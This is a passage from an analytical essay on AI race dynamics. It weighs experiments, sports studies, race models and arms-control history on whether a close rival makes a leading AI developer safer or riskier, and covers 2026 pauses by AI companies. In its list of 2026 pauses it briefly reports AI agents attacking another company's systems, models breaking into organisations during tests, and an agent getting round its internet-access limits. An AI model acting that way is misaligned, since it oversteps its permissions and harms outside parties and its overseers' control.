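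The effect reversed after players had themselves chosen Unsafe. The coefficient became −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so a larger lead was associated with more Unsafe play. The table converts the estimates for all four situations.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe when a player's lead is one step smaller |
|---|---|
| both Safe | +34% |
| own Safe, rival's Unsafe | +8% |
| own Unsafe, rival's Safe | −16% |
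| both Unsafe | −19% |

A shrinking lead was therefore associated with more risk-taking among players who had just been careful, and with less among those who had just taken a risk. This difference is better supported (p = 0.011) than the result in any single row. Players chose Safe only about 42% of the time, so both chose it in only a minority of rounds. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect for all situations, a larger lead did not reduce Unsafe play. It was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not significant.

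### Why the leaders in this game are unusual

A player could get ahead in this race only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival:

lead in steps = (own Unsafe choices − rival's Unsafe choices) / 2

Leaders were often people who liked choosing Unsafe, and some would have kept choosing it whatever their position. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having a lead from the effect of being the kind of person who gains one. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this problem, which may be why a lead appears to reduce Unsafe choices more in that version of the analysis. OpenAI, by contrast, may not have gained its January 2025 lead by taking more risks than DeepSeek.

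The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe. A player certain to lose could earn an extra 1.4 points per round by choosing Unsafe, with no danger of a setback. For a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice added 6.7 percentage points to the risk of losing the prize, an expected loss of almost 7 points. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of players who were behind to a fear of falling behind, but these payoffs could also explain it.

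The game differs most from the AI disasters people fear in that its setback falls only on the winner, while those disasters would also harm the losers. In the researchers' model of the game, when the maximum risk is 90%, the best strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. A player who does this against an Unsafe rival ends up half a step behind, so the rival wins and faces the setback alone. Letting a careless rival win would not protect the loser if the rival's AI could harm everyone.

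In that model, a population of players copies strategies that earn more. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but it fits the data best when players barely respond to earnings. With the fitted settings, when one strategy earns 50 points more than another, a player comparing the two adopts the better one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence that strategic thinking drove the choices.

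A leader with a shrinking lead is also in a different position from a player who is already behind. The analysis uses the size of the lead in the previous round but not whether it was growing or shrinking, so a player whose lead had just fallen from two steps to one counts the same as a player whose lead had just grown to one. Every player had a rival and could see the gap, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved alone or with the gap hidden. The players were also competing for £2, with no colleagues to object, no regulator and no reputation to lose.

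### When the experimenter assigns the lead

Giving some players a head start avoids part of this problem. Kassab and Xie (2025) did this in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, in which 94 people played 470 two-player races in a laboratory. Players needed 16 units of knowledge to win a prize. In each round they could buy none, one or two units, and the second unit cost three times as much as the first. If both invested, each received an extra unit, as if they had learned from each other. Some pairs started level, while in others one player started two or four units ahead.

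On a scale from 0 to 2, players invested about 1.7 on average when they were level, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. Leaders invested slightly less than level players, which fits the prediction that losing a lead makes a leader try harder. But investment rose mainly when the lead disappeared. After Kassab and Xie accounted for whether players were ahead, level or behind, a larger lead went with slightly more investment. That estimate combines leaders with followers, so it is weak evidence about leaders alone, but it gives no sign that they invest more as their lead shrinks from four units to two.

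Leaders also seem to have invested more than they needed to. In theory, a follower who is two or more units behind should give up, and the leader should then buy only one unit per round. Leaders bought 1.5 on average, though this includes some who led by just one unit, for whom investing more can make sense. Still, players who started ahead won about 95% of their races, so many of them could probably have invested less.

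An older experiment, reported in Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), tested the Harris and Vickers model of a race with luck and gave the theory less support. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. Even when one player pulled far ahead, the race did not turn into the near-monopoly that the theory predicted.

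Followers may have given up more readily in the newer experiment because progress there didn't depend on luck. A player who fell two units behind had little hope unless the leader eased off, whereas a follower in Zizzo's races could catch up through good luck. AI research also involves luck, so Zizzo's experiment, where followers were more persistent, is probably the better guide to how DeepSeek would behave.

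Neither experiment gave players a choice about safety. Players who invested more lost money but put no one in danger, so the results are evidence about racing but not about cutting safety.

### Athletes with a rival close behind

Professional sport has higher stakes, and some sports force athletes to choose between speed and care. Biathletes ski several laps and stop to shoot between them. Skiing fast just before shooting saves time but makes aiming harder. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (*Competition and Risk-Taking*, 2022) studied races in which all the athletes are on the course together and know how far away their rivals are. They measured how fast each athlete skied the last stretch before the final round of shooting.

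Athletes skied this stretch faster when more rivals were nearby and when the nearest ones were closer. Those who skied faster also missed more shots. The athletes' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured in a survey, did not explain the result.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of a company that shortens its tests because a rival is near. But the count of nearby rivals includes those both ahead and behind, and a leader has nobody ahead to chase. In Gürtler and colleagues' theoretical model, trailing athletes always go faster than their preferred pace, while a leader may go faster or slower. The researchers also advise managers who want careful employees not to tell them how they rank against each other. That advice agrees with the race models in which a hidden gap is safer than a visible small one.

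Weightlifters behave differently. Before each attempt, an athlete announces a weight, and a heavier one offers a higher score but a greater chance of failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the attempts of 3,763 athletes at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Leaders took less risk than the athletes just behind them. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. Athletes further down, for whom a medal was out of reach, became cautious again.

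A close follower could even make an athlete more careful. Athletes with a rival close behind and the next athlete far ahead announced 1.2 kg less than those with close rivals on both sides. They had a position to defend and little chance of improving it. This situation made up only about 4% of the observations, and the athletes in it were not in the lead. When more than half of the competitors were within 10 kg, athletes took more risk.

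The rules of the two sports may explain much of the difference. A weightlifter keeps the best successful lift, so choosing a modest weight does not reduce the score, whereas a biathlete who slows down loses time immediately. A leading AI company resembles the biathlete if careful testing delays its next model while rivals keep advancing. It is more like the weightlifter if its current products are good enough to keep its customers and a serious accident would harm it more than a delay.

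Motor racing offers more direct evidence about pressure from behind. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, were more likely to crash when more competitors were close enough to overtake them. This supports the fear that a leader under threat takes risks. A crash can injure other drivers, so the danger is at least partly shared, unlike the setback in the AI race experiment.

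Leading can also make people perform worse without making them take more risks. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that an athlete is at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. They found that tiredness explained little of the difference, and they suspect psychological pressure. A company that felt similar pressure could make more mistakes in its safety tests even if it didn't shorten them.

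### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games resemble the politics of AI more closely than experiments in which people choose between two buttons. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. It reports that races were destabilising and that teams reached international agreements, though these were often hard to keep robust.

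The games are useful because they let a leader do more than go faster. Unlike in the experiments, a team can also negotiate, steal a rival's work or respond to a crisis. But the games were not controlled experiments, so the facilitators' observations don't show whether teams acted as they did because of the small gap, the scenario, the rules or the people in the room. The designers also decide beforehand how dangerous the technology is and how much a team must give up for safety, and the race models' predictions depend on the same two assumptions.

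## Can a close rival make restraint more likely?

Teams in the Intelligence Rising games could negotiate with rivals, and some AI executives say they would like to do the same. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. A close follower might make such an agreement easier to reach because both sides have less to win from a race, but it might also make it harder because neither has time to spare.

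### Why a close rival might calm a leader

Michael Horowitz doubts that being first in AI brings a lasting advantage, and a leader that cannot win decisively gains less by racing. A close rival also has dangerous systems of its own, so each country could suffer from the other's accidents and benefits if the other is careful. A follower can offer restraint in exchange for the leader's only if it has something to hold back, and a country two years behind gives up little by promising not to develop systems that are still beyond its ability.

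Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expected to lose permanently might gamble, like the desperate followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, or attack the leader's data centres.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe how a small gap could lead to restraint. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends all profits. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that pauses can start again.

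In the restrained equilibrium, a leader that has just reached the limit of safety research slows to speed g. The follower continues at full speed until it draws level, and from then on they advance together at speed g. The leader therefore gives up its whole lead, which it will do only if the lead is small. This is easiest to see if the hazard beyond the safety limit is a constant, h. A firm's profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. The paper's formulas then give these values, relative to the leader's current profit:

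racing forever: R = 1/(r − α + β + h)

advancing together when level: P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

slowing down with a follower G behind: W + (P − W) × exp(−G/[(1 − g)W]), where W = 1/(r + β − gα)

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. A gap of 1 is the distance a firm covers in one unit of time at full speed. If h is 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 when the follower is 0.1 behind, so the leader slows, but only 0.337 when the follower is 0.5 behind, so the leader races. The leader switches from slowing to racing at a gap of about 0.29.

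In this example, a close follower makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing after it draws level, slowing down with a gap of 0.1 is worth 0.340, so the leader races. The danger must also be large enough. If h is 0.6, the leader slows down only for a follower less than about 0.04 behind, and if h is below 0.5, it never slows down. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profits, whereas a government may object to losing its lead even if both countries end up richer.

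The argument from shared danger depends on the follower seeing the danger. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania finds it odd that Beijing, which readily suppresses things it considers harmful, has not tried to slow AI research. Chinese officials may think the risk is small, or that they can be cautious only after catching up. If they think the risk is small, better models alone would not make China a willing partner in restraint.

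### When the Soviet Union caught up

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their forces and let inspectors check. The Soviet Union refused the offer, which would have kept it behind. It then built missiles quickly, while the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based ones in 1967. Talks began in November 1969, when the two countries had roughly equal numbers of missiles. In May 1972 they signed the SALT I agreements, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years and strictly limited defences against missiles.

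The order of events fits the idea that near-equals have something to trade. But by 1972 both countries also had satellites that could count missile silos from space, so neither had to let foreign inspectors in. The Soviet Union might have rejected an equal freeze in 1964 because of the inspections alone, and it might have accepted an unequal one later if satellites could verify it. This case alone cannot show whether near-equality or easier verification led to the agreement.

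SALT I also left out warheads, where the United States was ahead. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, years before the Soviet Union could. The agreement limited launchers, where the Soviet Union had caught up, but both sides went on to add thousands of warheads.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, draws a lesson from an American assessment of how to verify START, a later treaty on the same weapons. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and responding in time. Satellites helped with collecting information, but responding in time depended on how quickly a cheater could gain an advantage. Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself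 threaten a country's security. This problem could be worse for AI, since an inspector who checks how a company trains a model may also learn how to copy it.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The opposing argument is that a leader far in front has time to stop, test and repair its systems, and start again while still ahead, but a close follower takes that time away. Armstrong and colleagues express the same idea in a formula, and Gan describes the lead in months.

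His follower begins six months behind, in line with a range of four to eight months proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs more than six months to catch up:

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the progress the follower makes by learning from the leader, divided by the progress it makes alone. A follower that learns nothing from the leader closes the gap in six months. If half its progress comes from the leader, it takes about eight months. Gan's fuller model uses a share of 81%, which gives 12 months. Nobody has measured the real share, and Gan chose 81% to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time.

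In his model, a catastrophe happens 80% of the time if both countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If the follower also learns from the leader half as fast, the leader can pause for about 15 months, and the risk falls to 18%. These percentages are illustrative rather than forecasts. They assume that the leader's own full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both countries.

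Alberto applies this reasoning to 2026 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where he thinks the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China is too far behind. Amodei wants the West to remain able to slow down. He supports limits on chips, protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 similarly urge democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

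The weak point is that a leader might not use its lead to improve safety. There is some evidence that companies do. OpenAI tested GPT-4, which had no comparable rival, for far longer than GPT-4o, which it released with Google close behind. But American companies were months ahead of China when GPT-4o came out, and that lead did not result in longer testing.

A national lead can therefore allow time for safety work only if the leading country's companies agree not to race each other. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that commercial rivals will hold back, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Amodei proposes such an agreement among companies in democratic countries, but concedes that parts of it would be legally difficult without government help.

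It is also hard to tell how far Anthropic follows its own advice. Amodei claims that the company has made commercial sacrifices for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

People have used the threat from China to argue against safety rules at very different times. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the investor Marc Andreessen did so in a 2023 essay, long before R1, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. If a larger lead made those who held it more willing to accept safety rules, he should have been more open to them in 2023, when the US lead was larger.

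### What led companies to slow down in 2026

Chinese models stayed close behind in 2026, and Kimi K3 drew attention to them in July, but people still debated slowing down. Later that month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI if necessary, which is a smaller request than asking companies to slow down at once. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

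The companies then paused some of their own work:

- **August, OpenAI:** The company announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **August, Anthropic:** The company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests.
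- **September, OpenAI:** The company paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents.
- **September, OpenAI again:** The company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its instructions about what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters.

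All four decisions followed failures of control. None of the companies cited how far behind China was as a reason, so the decisions show that a close follower did not prevent restraint, but not that it encouraged restraint. They are also a mild test, because a two-week pause is only about 7% of a seven-month lead. A company might be less willing to pause for half a year.

Public concern grew too. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi says that many people in the debate became far more alarmed as details of the July incident emerged. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). By early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*.

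Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the July incident suggested more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about control, but he now believed that one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger.

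In his essay, he treated China as a limit on how far to slow down. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, agree on standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries, and support coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought this could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

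His view of China had changed little. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had said in January that China was second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. He had also said that month that he would prefer a pause if everyone joined. Faster progress and the summer's incidents can explain why he waited until September to propose slowing down, but the gap between the two countries cannot, because it was about as small in January.

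In November Amodei turned the proposal into principles for a law, including speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by then. He presented its November pause in frontier releases and training as a first step towards following the principles voluntarily. Anthropic gave up more in this pause than in the one in August, and Chinese rivals were still close at the time.

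### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Donald Trump gave China as his reason for refusing to slow down. According to Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*, he said the United States was ahead and had to stay there, since "whoever wins AI wins". This is the clearest case in 2026 of someone citing the follower as a reason not to slow down. But Trump had opposed AI regulation since before R1, and he described the United States as the leader rather than a country about to lose its lead, so a wider gap might not have changed his answer.

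China's reaction was hostile as well. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep America's monopoly. Amodei wants both countries to show restraint and the United States to keep its export controls. To Beijing, that probably looks much like Johnson's 1964 offer, a freeze that leaves the follower behind.

Yet on 25 September, less than two weeks after Trump's refusal, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

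The incident channel fits the argument from shared danger, because each country gains from early warning of the other's accidents. But it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Washington also kept trying to hold China back, and in November it tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### How quickly rivals must notice

Any agreement to slow down depends on each side noticing if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by assuming that a company's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time, L, and then becomes public. A company can use that time to build a lead before its rival responds. With the constant hazard used earlier, secretly racing is worth

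1/q − (1/q − R) × exp(−qL), where q = r − α + gβ + h

Mutual restraint holds if this is no more than P, the value of advancing together. The table uses the earlier example. The middle column gives the largest gap at which a leader slows down when it can see its rival, and the last column gives the longest delay that two firms that are level can tolerate.

| Hazard, h | Largest gap | Longest delay |
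|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any | any |

Transparency between rivals matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms do not hold back even when they get news about a rival immediately, and if it is high, a firm has reason to hold back even without watching its rival. At moderate danger, two firms that expect each other to race will still race, however quickly they get news about each other.

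The units do not correspond to months, but AI companies can hold a model back for a long time, as OpenAI did with o3. Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, because they would see a model before its release. Amodei's first step would therefore help American companies trust each other, but it would do little to reassure them about DeepSeek or Moonshot unless Chinese companies admitted evaluators too.

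### How long an agreement with China could last

Gan asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to stop improving AI while continuing safety research. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes improving AI gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival discovers this in time and the race resumes. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them.

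If monitors would make m discoveries a month on average, and the rival has w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − exp(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mw)] + 3.2 × exp(−mw), which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

A 32% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Under both conditions, an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

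At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme would therefore take only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The time needed falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, although neither country's models have improved.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
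|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| the leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| the follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| the follower has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader | never holds |
| the countries are level, and 12 months of secret progress is decisive | 12.4 |

Too much fear of catastrophe can also weaken the agreement. In these examples, the leader threatens to answer cheating by racing again. But if it thinks a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, it would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows this. When Gan uses the much higher risks from his own scenario, an agreement can hold only between about month 6 and month 10, after safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

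Gan's results conflict with the idea that near-equals can agree more easily. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But an agreement can last longer when the leader expects less control over AI from racing. In the main example, each country expects half the control if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from an agreement, which can then hold only until month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, it can hold until month 25.7.

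Export controls could therefore both help and hurt an agreement. They slow China's own research, which gives the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they also make an American victory more likely, which gives China less reason to comply.
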